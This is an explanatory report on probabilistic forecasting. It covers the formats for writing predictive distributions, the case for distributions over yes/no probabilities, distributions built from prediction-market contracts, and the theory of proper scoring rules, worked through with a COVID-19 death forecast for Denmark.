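# Forecasting with Probability Distributions: From Yes/No Predictions to Scored Predictive Distributions

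## What a forecast distribution is and how it is written down

A probabilistic forecast states how likely the possible outcomes are, instead of naming only the one the forecaster expects. Methods for grading such forecasts developed in meteorology from about 1950. Forecasters now publish probabilities for floods, earthquakes, epidemics, energy use, population growth and inflation (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025, *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*). Some forecasts concern an event that either happens or does not, such as rain tomorrow. When the forecast is of a quantity, such as the number of people an epidemic will kill, the forecaster has to choose how much detail to give.

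In the post *Use Normal Predictions*, Jan Christian Refsgaard predicted during the early lockdown of 2020 how many people in Denmark would have died of COVID-19 by January 2022. Such a forecast can be written in three ways. A point estimate is a single number, here 15,000 deaths. A threshold question turns the quantity into a yes/no event, and the answer is one probability, here an 84% chance that deaths exceed 10,000. A predictive distribution spreads probability over all the values the quantity might take. Refsgaard's was a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 5,000. The actual number of deaths was 3,200.

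The normal distribution is a symmetric bell curve determined entirely by its mean, which is the location of the peak, and its standard deviation, which sets the width. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

From here on, the unit is a thousand deaths. Forecast A is Refsgaard's, written N(15, 5). The second number is the standard deviation, though many statisticians put the variance, its square, there instead and would write N(15, 25) for the same curve. Forecast B, made up for comparison, is N(15, 10), which has the same centre and twice the width. In every later section, both forecasts are scored against the outcome, 3.2.

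### Density, cumulative distribution and quantiles

The density is the height of the curve at a given value. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ it is

f(x) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

A peaks at a height of 0.080 and B at 0.040, since a curve twice as wide must be half as tall to enclose the same total area of 1. Probabilities are areas under the curve, not heights. The strip between 10 and 11 under A is 1 wide and on average 0.053 high, so the chance of an outcome in that strip is 5.3%. A strip of no width has no area, so any single value has probability zero, even if the density there is large.

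The height also depends on the unit. A's peak drops to 0.00008 if deaths are counted one by one and rises to 8 if they are counted in hundreds of thousands, so a density above 1 is not an error. At the outcome, 3.2, the density is 0.0049 under A and 0.0199 under B, about four times as high.

The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, adds up the area under the density curve from the left. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) defines it as F(x) = P(y ≤ x), the probability that the outcome y is at most x. For A, 10 is one standard deviation below the mean. By the 68% rule, 32% of the probability lies more than one standard deviation from the mean, and half of that is on the low side, so F(10) is 16%. The chance of more than 10 is therefore 84%, which is Refsgaard's threshold forecast. For B, 10 is only half a standard deviation below the mean, and a table of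 the normal distribution gives F(10) = 31%, so the chance of more than 10 is 69%. Every threshold question about the quantity corresponds to one point on the CDF.

A quantile is the value that has a given probability below it, so finding one reverses the calculation of a CDF. The 5% quantile has 5% of the probability below it, and the 50% quantile is the median. In a normal distribution the quantile is μ + zσ, where z is a fixed number for each level (−1.645 for 5%, −0.674 for 25%, 0 for the median). *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (Wadsworth and Niemi, 2025) gives the general definition, in which the quantile at level p is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least p. "Smallest" matters only when the CDF increases in jumps, as it does for some of the formats below.

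| In thousands of deaths | Forecast A, N(15, 5) | Forecast B, N(15, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 10 | 84% | 69% |
| 5% quantile | 6.8 | −1.4 |
| 25% quantile | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Median | 15 | 15 |
| 75% quantile | 18.4 | 21.7 |
| 95% quantile | 23.2 | 31.4 |
| Chance of 3.2 or fewer | 0.9% | 11.9% |
| Chance of fewer than 0 | 0.1% | 6.7% |

Two forecasters who report only a point estimate of 15 look identical, whichever of these curves they have in mind.

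Lindgren attributes the width of the predictive distribution to two sources. The outcome would be somewhat random even if the forecaster knew exactly how the epidemic worked, and the forecaster is also uncertain about how it works. The variances from the two sources add. If deaths would scatter around their expected level with a standard deviation of 3, and the forecaster were unsure of that level with a standard deviation of 4, the predictive distribution would have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, the width of A. A forecaster who counts only the scatter will report a distribution that is too narrow. Refsgaard judged the width as a whole, which is also legitimate.

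The last row of the table shows that both forecasts put some probability on negative deaths, which are impossible, because a normal curve has no lower limit. The error is trivial for A, but B has a fifteenth of its probability below zero and a 5% quantile of minus 1,400 deaths. Refsgaard meets the same problem in a normal forecast of the price of Bitcoin and offers two simple repairs. One is to use a different standard deviation on each side of the centre, joining two half-curves. The other is to forecast in factors instead of amounts, so that the logarithm of the quantity follows the normal curve. For example, a forecaster might give deaths a median of 15 and a 68% chance of being within a factor of two of that, between 7.5 and 30. This distribution has no probability below zero and a long tail to the right. Its mean is 19 although its median is 15, so the point estimate from a lopsided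 distribution depends on which summary the forecaster picks. A and B stay normal here because the arithmetic is easy to follow.

### Five formats

On paper a distribution is a curve, but a forecaster has to send somebody numbers.

The most compact format is a named distribution, written as the family and its parameters, such as "normal, 15, 5". It needs the fewest numbers of the disease-forecasting formats that Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich (2023) compare in *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks*. It also leaves no gaps, because the formula gives a density at every value. But the forecaster's belief has to fit one of the available curves, which rules out a belief with two peaks. A reader of Refsgaard's post pointed out that a normal forecast of Joe Biden's vote share leaves practically no room for the possibility that he dies before election day. A mixture,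 which is a weighted sum of several named curves, can add a small second peak for that possibility. Wadsworth and colleagues recommend mixtures for this flexibility and find that they need only modest storage. A mixture of 17 curves fills 136 spreadsheet cells, against 138 for the list of 23 quantiles that COVID-19 forecasters in the United States submitted.

A binned forecast divides the range into intervals and gives a probability for each. With cuts at 5, 10, 15 and 20, A becomes 2%, 14%, 34%, 34% and 16%, and B becomes 16%, 15%, 19%, 19% and 31%. Bins can represent a distribution of any shape, but they lose all detail within each interval, and the open bin at the top treats 21 and 200 as the same outcome. Narrower bins keep more detail but require longer lists of probabilities. The influenza contest of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used up to 131 bins between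 0% and 13%. Whoever designs the bins must also choose the range before knowing where the outcome might fall. This was hard in spring 2020, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams, gave up on bins and asked for quantiles.

A list of quantiles fixes the probabilities and lets the forecaster supply the values. Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026), in *modelimportance*, print a real one, a forecast made on 17 December 2022 of influenza hospital admissions in Massachusetts one week later:

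| Level | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 496 | 536 | 566 | 582 | 598 | 629 | 668 |

The middle half of the probability lies between 566 and 598. The actual number came out above 668, where the list places 5% of the probability but doesn't specify how it is spread. The same is true of the lowest 5%. For example, A's 5% quantile is 6.8, and two forecasters could submit the same list while spreading the probability below 6.8 differently. One might spread it evenly from 0 to 6.8, which gives a density of 0.007 at the outcome of 3.2. The other might put it all between 6 and 6.8, which gives a density of zero there.

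Quantiles are nonetheless the standard in the forecasting hubs that health agencies and universities run, partly because a team can compute them from any kind of model. Kim and colleagues count 31 hubs built on the shared software as of March 2026. The evidence is more mixed for people who forecast by judgement. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people the same questions in both bin and quantile formats. One question was the closing value of the dollar in roubles on 31 May 2024. In the bin version, participants divided 100 points among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95"; in the quantile version, they filled in values for 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. A person's accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the last at 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins, so the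 quantile answers identified good forecasters much more reliably. But some participants wrote quantiles in an impossible order, such as a 25% value below the 5% value, so their answers did not describe a distribution.

A slider lets a forecaster draw a distribution without entering numbers. On Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts world events, the user drags handles to set the position and width of a bell curve, and can combine up to four weighted curves. The site once used a normal curve and later switched to a logistic one, which has a similar shape but somewhat heavier tails. Its programming interface stores the CDF at 201 points across the question's range. If the range of the Danish question ran from 0 to 40 thousand deaths, that would be one value for every 200 deaths. With the lower end closed at zero, the CDF must start at zero, so negative deaths get no probability. Each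 step must rise by at least 0.00005 and at most 0.2, which prevents forecasters from ruling out part of the range or putting all the probability on one point. Beyond the ends of the range, the site collects only total probabilities, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that an outcome there counts as a yes/no question. B has 0.6% of its probability above 40 thousand, which the site would store as a single number.

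The remaining format is a set of samples, which is the natural one for simulations. A weather model run fifty times from slightly different starting conditions produces fifty outcomes, and that set, called an ensemble, represents the distribution. Ten draws from A might be 8, 11, 12, 14, 15, 15, 17, 18, 20 and 23. Their CDF is a step function that rises by a tenth at each draw, and it puts the chance of more than 10 at 90%, while the true figure is 84%. More draws make the CDF smoother, but describing the tails well takes many of them. An outcome of 3.2 or less has a 0.9% chance under A, so about 40% of all samples of a hundred draws would contain no value that low. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, a 2022 paper on software for scoring forecasts, also warns that samples lose precision in the tails.

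As the hubs use these formats, only samples can show how several quantities vary together. *Model output*, part of the hubs' documentation, explains that quantiles, bins and CDF values describe one quantity at a time, whereas a sample can consist of whole trajectories, such as admissions in each of the next four weeks. The trajectories show whether a bad first week tends to go with a bad second one, which is needed to calculate the chance that the four-week total overwhelms a hospital.

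Language models also usually give their forecast distributions as samples. A model writes a number digit by digit, so a user has to request the number repeatedly to get a distribution. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, drew 100 samples per question from Llama-2-7B. They then trained small auxiliary networks to estimate the median and other quantiles from the model's internal state. The estimates were close to the sampled values and did not require repeated runs.

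### What each format allows a scorer to compute

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into one number; in this report, lower is always better. The report mainly uses two rules, and the forecast's format determines which of them a scorer can calculate. The logarithmic score requires the density at the outcome, or the probability of the bin that contains it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) requires the whole CDF.

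| Format | Numbers per forecast | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named distribution | 3 to 5 | yes | yes |
| Bins | 262 for 131 bins | yes, for the bin as a whole | yes, to the width of a bin |
| Quantile list | 46 for 23 levels | no | approximately, through the weighted interval score |
| Slider curve | 201 | yes, inside the range | yes, inside the range |
| Samples | hundreds or thousands | only after smoothing | yes |

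The smoothing in the last row places a small bump on each draw and adds the bumps up into a curve. Krystalli, Reich and colleagues caution in *Tools for Scoring and Evaluating Hubverse Model Outputs*, the manual for the hubs' scoring software, that this method may be unsuitable for forecasts of whole numbers, such as death counts.

Conversion between formats is easy in one direction. *The Zoltar forecast archive* (2020), a paper on a public store of forecasts, explains that a named distribution converts cleanly to samples, bins or quantiles, and samples convert to bins or quantiles. Converting in the other direction requires adding information that the format left out. Wadsworth and Niemi fit a smooth curve to the reported quantiles and attach an uncertainty to the fit. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict numbers from tables of data, converts every forecast into a histogram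 by interpolating the CDF, cutting the range into equal bins and treating the probability within each bin as evenly spread. The logarithmic score of a model that produced only quantiles therefore depends partly on the interpolation. In the tails it can depend mostly on the interpolation, as with the two forecasters who shared A's 5% quantile.

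## Why report a distribution instead of a yes/no probability

You can calculate a yes/no probability from a distribution but not the other way round, because many distributions give the same probability. Refsgaard's 84% chance of more than 10,000 Danish deaths follows from forecast A, which is N(15, 5) in thousands, but also from N(11, 1) and N(25, 15), because all three are centred one standard deviation above 10. The outcome was 3.2, so all three forecasts are equally wrong on the yes/no question. They differ much more as forecasts of the number, since the outcome lies 7.8 standard deviations below the centre of N(11, 1), 2.4 below the centre of A and 1.5 below the centre of N(25, 15).

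### The reasons behind a probability

Refsgaard makes this argument in *Use Normal Predictions* with the 2020 US election. Three forecasts of Joe Biden's share of the popular vote, in percent, are N(50.67, 0.5), N(54, 3) and N(58, 6). Each gives him about a 91% chance of getting more than 50%. The first forecaster expects a narrow win and is very sure of the margin, while the last expects a landslide but allows for large errors in the polls. Refsgaard puts the actual share at 52%.

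| Forecast | Above 50 | Above 55 | Above 50, if the centre drops by 3 | Position of the result, 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(50.67, 0.5) | 91% | 0% | 0% | 2.7 standard deviations above the centre |
| N(54, 3) | 91% | 37% | 63% | 0.7 below |
| N(58, 6) | 91% | 69% | 80% | 1.0 below |

For a reader who only wants to know who will win, 91% is a complete answer on the day the forecast appears, but it isn't enough to update the forecast when news arrives. The fourth column shows each forecaster's probability after news that the polls have overstated Biden by three points, with the centre of each distribution lowered accordingly. The 91% becomes 0%, 63% or 80% depending on the distribution, so a reader who had only the 91% could not work out the new probability.

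### Readers with different costs

A forecaster who picks a threshold has to guess which one matters to the reader. Suppose a hospital network is ordering doses of a drug, and forecast A now describes demand in thousands of doses. Each leftover dose wastes $1, and each missing dose costs $4 because the network has to buy it elsewhere in a hurry.

The network should keep adding doses to the order as long as the next one saves more, on average, than it wastes. The next dose saves $4 if demand exceeds the order q and wastes $1 if it doesn't, so it is worth buying while 4 × (1 − F(q)) > F(q), or F(q) < 4/5. The best order is therefore the 80% quantile, which is 15 + 0.84 × 5 = 19.2 thousand doses for A and 23.4 thousand for B. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to decide in the morning how many papers to buy.

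Under A, ordering 19.2 thousand doses has an average cost of $7,000, compared with $10,000 for ordering the point estimate of 15 thousand. A different buyer, who loses $4 on each leftover dose and $1 on each missing one, should order the 20% quantile, 10.8 thousand. Both buyers can find their order from the same distribution. From the threshold forecast, an 84% chance of more than 10 thousand, the first buyer can tell that 10 thousand is too few but not how many more to order.

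The 80% quantile is still useful when the curve's width is quite far off. This matters because the quantile depends on the width, which people judge badly. Suppose B is the correct distribution, but the network orders 19.2 thousand based on A, which is half as wide. Its average cost is $15,400, compared with $14,000 for the ideal order and $20,000 for ordering the point estimate. The order based on A still achieves most of the possible saving.

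### Being right about the event and wrong about the payoff

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Nassim Taleb (2019), a former options trader who writes about rare events, tells of a trader whose manager asks whether the market will go up or down. The trader answers "up", and the manager is furious to discover that the firm's position profits from a fall. The answer and the position are consistent. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10% (the numbers are made up), it will probably rise, but its average change is a loss of 2.3%. Taleb makes the same point about publishing on Edge, a website of essays by scientists. A book that will very likely flop can be worth publishing, because a small chance of a huge success can outweigh the likely loss.

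Taleb gives the example of a fund that bets on calm markets. Each day it earns 1 − x², where x is the size of the day's price move in standard deviations. The fund predicts that the average move over a week will be below 1. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and in another they are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is correct each time, but the fund earns 2 in the first week and loses 18 in the second. Taleb presents this as a simplified version of what happened to XIV, an investment product that collapsed in February 2018.

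The harm from outcomes above a threshold K can be estimated in two ways. The correct way is to add up every outcome above K, weighted by its density, which gives I₁ = ∫ x f(x) dx from K upwards. The shortcut is to multiply the threshold by the chance of passing it, which gives I₂ = K × P(X > K). The ratio I₁/I₂ is the average outcome above K divided by K. Under A, the average outcome above 20 is 22.6, so the ratio is 1.13. For a normal curve, the ratio approaches 1 as K increases. For a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α), the ratio is α/(α − 1) at every threshold. The "80/20" distribution of wealth has an α of about 1.16, so the average outcome above K is about seven times K. Someone who knows only the probability of a "disaster" under such a distribution has very little idea how bad it would be.

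A predictive distribution solves the trader's problem because anyone who has its density f can calculate the average of any payoff g as ∫ g(x) f(x) dx. It solves the power-law problem only if the forecaster gets the tail right. A normal curve gives an average of 22.6 for outcomes above 20, which is useless if the true tail follows a power law. Taleb also concludes that managing risk is mostly about changing one's exposure, and that good forecasts are secondary.

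Taleb and several co-authors later used the argument to criticise superforecasting, a research programme that finds and trains unusually accurate amateur forecasters. The programme grew out of tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were meant to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon. The organisers deliberately chose events with a chance of between 10% and 90%, because questions that everybody gets right don't show who forecasts well. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the programme's average Brier scores, which measure the squared error of yes/no probabilities, were 25% to 70% lower than those of competing groups. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that a warning about catastrophe depends on a probability, stated or not, because somebody has to decide which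 far-fetched scenarios to ignore.

The two sides mostly agree on the format. Tetlock and colleagues agree that assessing the risk of, say, a war that kills millions would require continuous distributions and a scoring rule that penalizes forecasters for neglecting tiny probabilities. They expect the benefits of their training to fade as events become rarer, and they note that nobody has tested at what point they disappear.

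### What one resolved question teaches

Refsgaard gave Biden a 91% chance of winning the popular vote, and Biden's win revealed little about how good that forecast was. Refsgaard's forecast for Biden's vote share, N(54, 3), could be checked in more detail. The result of 52% was about two thirds of a standard deviation below the centre, at the edge of the middle half of the distribution, which is weak evidence that the width was about right. A distribution adds even more when the yes/no forecast is 50%. The blogger Scott Alexander gave Bitcoin even odds of being above $3,000 in 2019, and no price could have counted against that forecast. N(3000, 1500) also gives even odds, but a price of $10,000 would have counted against it, because that is 4.7 standard deviations from the centre.

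How many questions this saves depends on the forecaster's mistake. For example, their normal distributions might be too narrow, so that claims of the form "the outcome will exceed X" made with 90% confidence come true only 80% of the time.

If claims given a 90% probability actually come true 80% of the time, and each is checked as a yes/no question, the share of n claims that come true has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or 0.4/√n. The gap between 90% and 80% reaches two standard errors when n is 64.

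Stated standard deviations can be checked by subtracting the forecast's centre from each outcome and dividing by the stated standard deviation. If the stated values are right, the results should have a standard deviation of 1. If a normal forecast has the right centre but gives a 90% chance of exceeding X when the true chance is 80%, its standard deviation is too small. The forecast places X 1.28 stated standard deviations below the centre, while the true chance places it 0.84 true standard deviations below, so the true standard deviation is 1.28/0.84 = 1.52 times the stated one. The standard error of a standard deviation estimated from n outcomes is about 1/√(2n) of its size, so the excess of 0.52 reaches two standard errors after about 17 outcomes.

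| Forecaster's mistake | Yes/no questions needed | Quantities needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% claims of "above X" come true 80% of the time | 64 | 17 |
| 90% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time | 64 | 41 |
| 99% claims of "above X" come true 97% of the time | 291 | 55 |

The saving is smaller in the second row because the forecaster's distributions there are too narrow by a factor of only 1.28. The third row supports Refsgaard's remark that checking 99% claims requires hundreds of such claims. The counts use the standard error at the forecaster's true hit rate. If they instead used the standard error for a well-calibrated forecaster, the first two rows would be 36 against 8 and 36 against 25.

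These calculations assume that outcomes are normally distributed, that the forecasts' centres are right on average, that every distribution is too narrow by the same factor, and that the questions are independent. Even then, a forecaster with this many questions would see a gap of at least two standard errors only about half the time, because that is the average gap. Heavier tails reduce the advantage. If forecasts and outcomes both follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the 41 in the second row becomes about 55. Independence is also doubtful, since one surprise, such as a pandemic, can spoil many forecasts at once, but that affects both columns.

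Refsgaard uses the same distances, from two forecasts, to calculate a factor by which a forecaster could widen future distributions. A commenter called SimonM objected strongly to drawing such a precise correction from so little data.

### Where yes/no questions do better

SimonM also had a broader objection. When people ask whether a question they are writing for Metaculus should be about a number or a yes/no event, SimonM almost always answers "make it binary". Yes/no questions attract more forecasters, who find them easier to reason about and update them more often, and the public can follow a single probability over time more easily than a shifting curve. SimonM thinks these advantages almost always outweigh the extra detail a distribution provides. Refsgaard agreed with most of this and hoped that teaching people to write distributions would slowly change the balance, but called this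 "probably a pipe dream".

Neither of them offered data on how many fewer people forecast when a question is numerical. The advice is also meant for questions put to a crowd. Someone who keeps a private list of twenty forecasts a year doesn't need to attract other forecasters, and for them the number of questions matters most. Another commenter suggested a compromise for websites, in which the forecaster draws a distribution of the vote share and the software converts it to a probability of winning.

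A second weakness is handling unusual cases, such as a candidate's death before the election. The reader who raised this example put its chance at 1% to 5%. A yes/no forecaster can account for a 3% chance of death by lowering 91% to 88%, but a forecaster who wrote N(54, 3) has no parameter to adjust for it. Refsgaard dealt with this by splitting the forecast into a 97% probability that Biden would live and a normal curve that applies only if he did. This works, but the curve could not have been graded if Biden had died, whereas a mixture could have been graded in either case.

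Heavier tails, like those of the logistic curve on Metaculus, are a more general but modest remedy. A logistic curve with A's centre and standard deviation gives a 1.4% chance of 3.2 thousand deaths or fewer, compared with A's 0.9%. Changing the curve family would not have fixed Refsgaard's forecast, which needed a different centre or a much greater width.

Some questions have no quantity behind them. Taleb, who is harsh about yes/no forecasts in general, lists several cases where the yes/no format fits:

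- an election with two possible results, though not its economic effects
- whether a patient survives a given period, though not how long the patient lives
- whether a particular customer buys a product, though not how many units a company sells

The same holds for a decision with a fixed trigger. If a law closes schools once deaths pass 10,000, a head teacher preparing for closure needs only the probability that deaths will pass that number.

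Another argument for distributions is that writing one reduces overconfidence by making people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore, but the evidence from earlier experiments is ambiguous. People who divided probability among a set of ranges ended up with wider 90% intervals than people who stated an interval directly. However, the ranges on the screen may simply have prompted them to put some probability on outcomes they thought impossible. Hu and Simmons (2023) removed this problem in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* by asking everyone the same question about confidence afterwards.

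In one of Hu and Simmons's ten experiments, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then spread probability over eight ranges of points, some gave a 90% interval, and some did neither. All rated the chance that their guess was within five points of the actual score, and chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet paying 40 cents if it was. Across the ten experiments, writing a distribution usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons had expected it to make people less confident, and their explanation is that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe. Since writing a distribution doesn't seem to improve the forecaster's judgement, the case for distributions has to rest on what readers and scorers can do with them.

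### Building a distribution from yes/no contracts

Yes/no probabilities for the same quantity at several thresholds can be combined into a distribution. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and for many economic statistics it offers a series of contracts at rising thresholds. If traders believed forecast A, contracts on more than 5, 10, 15 and 20 thousand deaths would cost about $0.98, $0.84, $0.50 and $0.16. Subtracting each price from the one before it gives probabilities of 14%, 34% and 34% for the ranges between thresholds. That leaves 2% for 5 thousand deaths or fewer and 16% for more than 20 thousand. These are the same five bins as in the binned version of A.

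*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) applies this to the US central bank's interest rate. On 22 July 2025, the contract for a rate above 4.0% in December last traded at $0.40 and the one for a rate above 4.25% at $0.22. The difference implies an 18% chance that the upper end of the bank's target range would be 4.25%. Interest rate futures, the traditional source, give only an average, so an analyst has to assume that just two outcomes are possible to get probabilities from them. For the October 2025 meeting, Kalshi's contracts implied some probability for each of seven outcomes.

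Subtracting the prices of neighbouring contracts can give a negative probability for the bin between them. Contracts far from the centre trade rarely, so an old price for a high threshold can exceed a fresh one for a lower threshold. Diercks and colleagues prevent this by building the distribution outwards from the most likely outcome. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. Prices can also differ from beliefs. A trader who would suffer from high inflation might pay 25 cents for a contract with a 20% chance of paying out, as insurance. Diercks and colleagues find some sign of this, since low inflation and low unemployment occur slightly more often than the prices imply, but they judge the distributions fairly well calibrated overall.

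The top bin has no upper limit, so anyone calculating an average has to choose a midpoint for it. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) does this for Kalshi's temperature contracts, then repeats the comparison with the median, which doesn't depend on the tails. The market still beats the weather forecast. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) instead fits a normal curve to the prices of inflation contracts on Polymarket, another exchange. This fills in the tails but requires assuming their shape. Taleb argues that yes/no bets could match an open-ended payoff only if there were infinitely many of them.

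Point forecasts taken from these distributions compare well with expert forecasts. On the day of release, the median of Kalshi's distribution for headline inflation missed by an average of 0.063 percentage points, versus 0.081 for Bloomberg's consensus of economists. Diercks and colleagues find no significant difference between the two sources for unemployment or core inflation, which excludes food and energy.

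Angelini tests whether the rest of the distribution adds anything, using 40 monthly releases of US inflation, of which 13 came in above 0.4%. An hour before each release, the economists' consensus was above 0.4% for 8 of the 13, and so was the average of Kalshi's distribution. A rule that predicted inflation above 0.4% whenever Kalshi's contracts gave it at least a 50% chance identified 10 of the 13, with one false alarm. Two more correct predictions are weak evidence. The rule also uses only the contract at 0.4%, so it shows the value of a probability over a point estimate but provides little evidence about the value of a whole distribution.

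Another of Angelini's results does depend on having several thresholds. When inflation had exceeded the consensus by 0.1 points the month before, the probability traders gave to inflation above 0.3% was 4.7 percentage points higher, with similar but smaller rises at 0.4% and 0.5%. The gap between the market's average and the new consensus hardly changed.

### How practice changed

The American weather service began running ensemble forecasts every day in December 1992, so that a forecaster could count how many of the simulated futures brought a storm. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts started at about the same time, on three days a week, and went daily in 1994. The Bank of England started publishing its inflation forecast as a fan of widening bands in 1996. Metaculus began with yes/no questions and added numerical ones on 31 December 2016. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016)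 explains that forecasters spread a fixed amount of probability over the range and earn more points the more of it they placed on the number that occurs. Distributional forecasts reached a wide public audience with the COVID-19 pandemic, and Kalshi's economic contracts date from 2021. But Zhu and colleagues observe that most forecasting tournaments still ask for the probabilities of discrete events.

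## What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule can look sensible and still reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, so an 80% forecast scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus applies this rule to a forecast of whether a fair die will show a six. A forecaster who reports the true chance, 1/6, scores 0.83 if another face comes up and 0.17 if the six does, averaging 0.72. A forecaster who also believes the chance is 1/6 but reports 5% averages 0.80.

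Statisticians call this the linear scoring rule. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* gives it as an example of a rule that seems sensible at first. The average number of points changes linearly with the reported probability, so the best report is 0% for any event less likely than not and 100% for any event more likely than not. A similar problem arises if the points equal the forecast density at the outcome. Someone who believes forecast A, N(15, 5), would expect to average 0.056 points by reporting A and 0.078 by reporting N(15, 1), a curve they consider far too narrow.

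Two other rules fix the problem in the die example. The Brier score of a yes/no forecast is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The table gives the average score under each rule when the true chance of a six is 1/6. It shows the linear rule as 1 minus the points so that lower is better for all three rules.

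| Reported chance of a six | Linear rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 0.167 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.200 | 0.153 | 0.542 |
| 16.7% (true) | 0.278 | 0.139 | 0.451 |
| 30% | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.498 |

### The definition

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write S(P, y) for the score of forecast P when the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for the average score of P when the outcomes follow the distribution Q. A rule is proper if

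S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes Q cannot expect a better score from reporting any other distribution. It is strictly proper if the forecaster expects a worse score from every other report. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper for yes/no events.

A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. If every forecast gets a score of 1, a forecaster gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. A less trivial example is a rule that takes a whole distribution for Danish deaths but applies the Brier score only to the chance of more than 10 thousand. A forecaster who believes A has no reason to misstate that chance, but could submit N(11, 1) instead and get the same score, because the chance is 84% under both distributions.

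### The part no forecaster can remove

If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p, the average Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Multiplying this out and regrouping gives

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term doesn't contain p, so it stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. It is larger for less predictable events, ranging from 0 for a certainty to 0.25 for a coin toss. The second term is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p = q. For the die, the first term is 0.139, and reporting 5% adds 0.014.

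Every proper rule's expected score splits in this way. Waghmare and Ziegel call the irreducible part the entropy, H(Q) = S(Q, Q), and the penalty the divergence, S(P, Q) − H(Q). For the log score, these are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, both standard in information theory.

The two parts help to interpret the scores of forecasts A and B on whether deaths would exceed 10 thousand. Deaths did not exceed that number, so A scored 0.84² = 0.71 and B scored 0.69² = 0.48. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Before the outcome was known, someone who believed A expected a score of only 0.13 from reporting A's probability and 0.16 from reporting B's. They therefore had no reason to move towards B, although B turned out to score better.

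The irreducible part of the score differs between questions, so average scores are a poor way to compare forecasters who answered different questions. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) makes this point about weather, which is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others. The difference also affects which questions people choose to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that someone who wants to keep an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true chance, q, lies between 20% and 80%. This holds even if they know q exactly, because their expected score, q(1 − q), is above 0.16 throughout that range.

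### Why every proper rule comes from a concave function

For a yes/no event, the average score of a fixed report p, plotted against the true chance q, is a straight line from its score for "no" at q = 0 to its score for "yes" at q = 1. An honest forecaster, who reports q itself, has an average score of H(q). If the rule is proper, no report has a lower average score than the honest one, so no line goes below the curve H, and the line for report p touches the curve at q = p. The curve therefore lies under all of its tangent lines, which means it is concave, bending downwards like an arch.

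The construction also works in reverse, so any arch gives a proper scoring rule. The two scores for a forecast p are the heights at which the arch's tangent at p meets the left and right edges. For the arch q(1 − q) and p = 0.2, the tangent touches at a height of 0.16 and has a slope of 0.6. It meets the left edge at 0.04 and the right edge at 0.64, which are the Brier scores of a 20% forecast, 0.2² and 0.8². If part of the arch is straight, all forecasts along that stretch share a tangent and get the same scores, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

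The theory took several decades to reach its general form. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic score in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score soon afterwards. In 1956 John McCarthy described all the proper rules for a finite set of outcomes, though Border notes in *Convexity and incentive design* that McCarthy gave no proof. Leonard Savage developed the result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to general outcomes, including forecasts that give a whole distribution for a quantity. They treat scores as rewards, so their curve is convex rather than concave.

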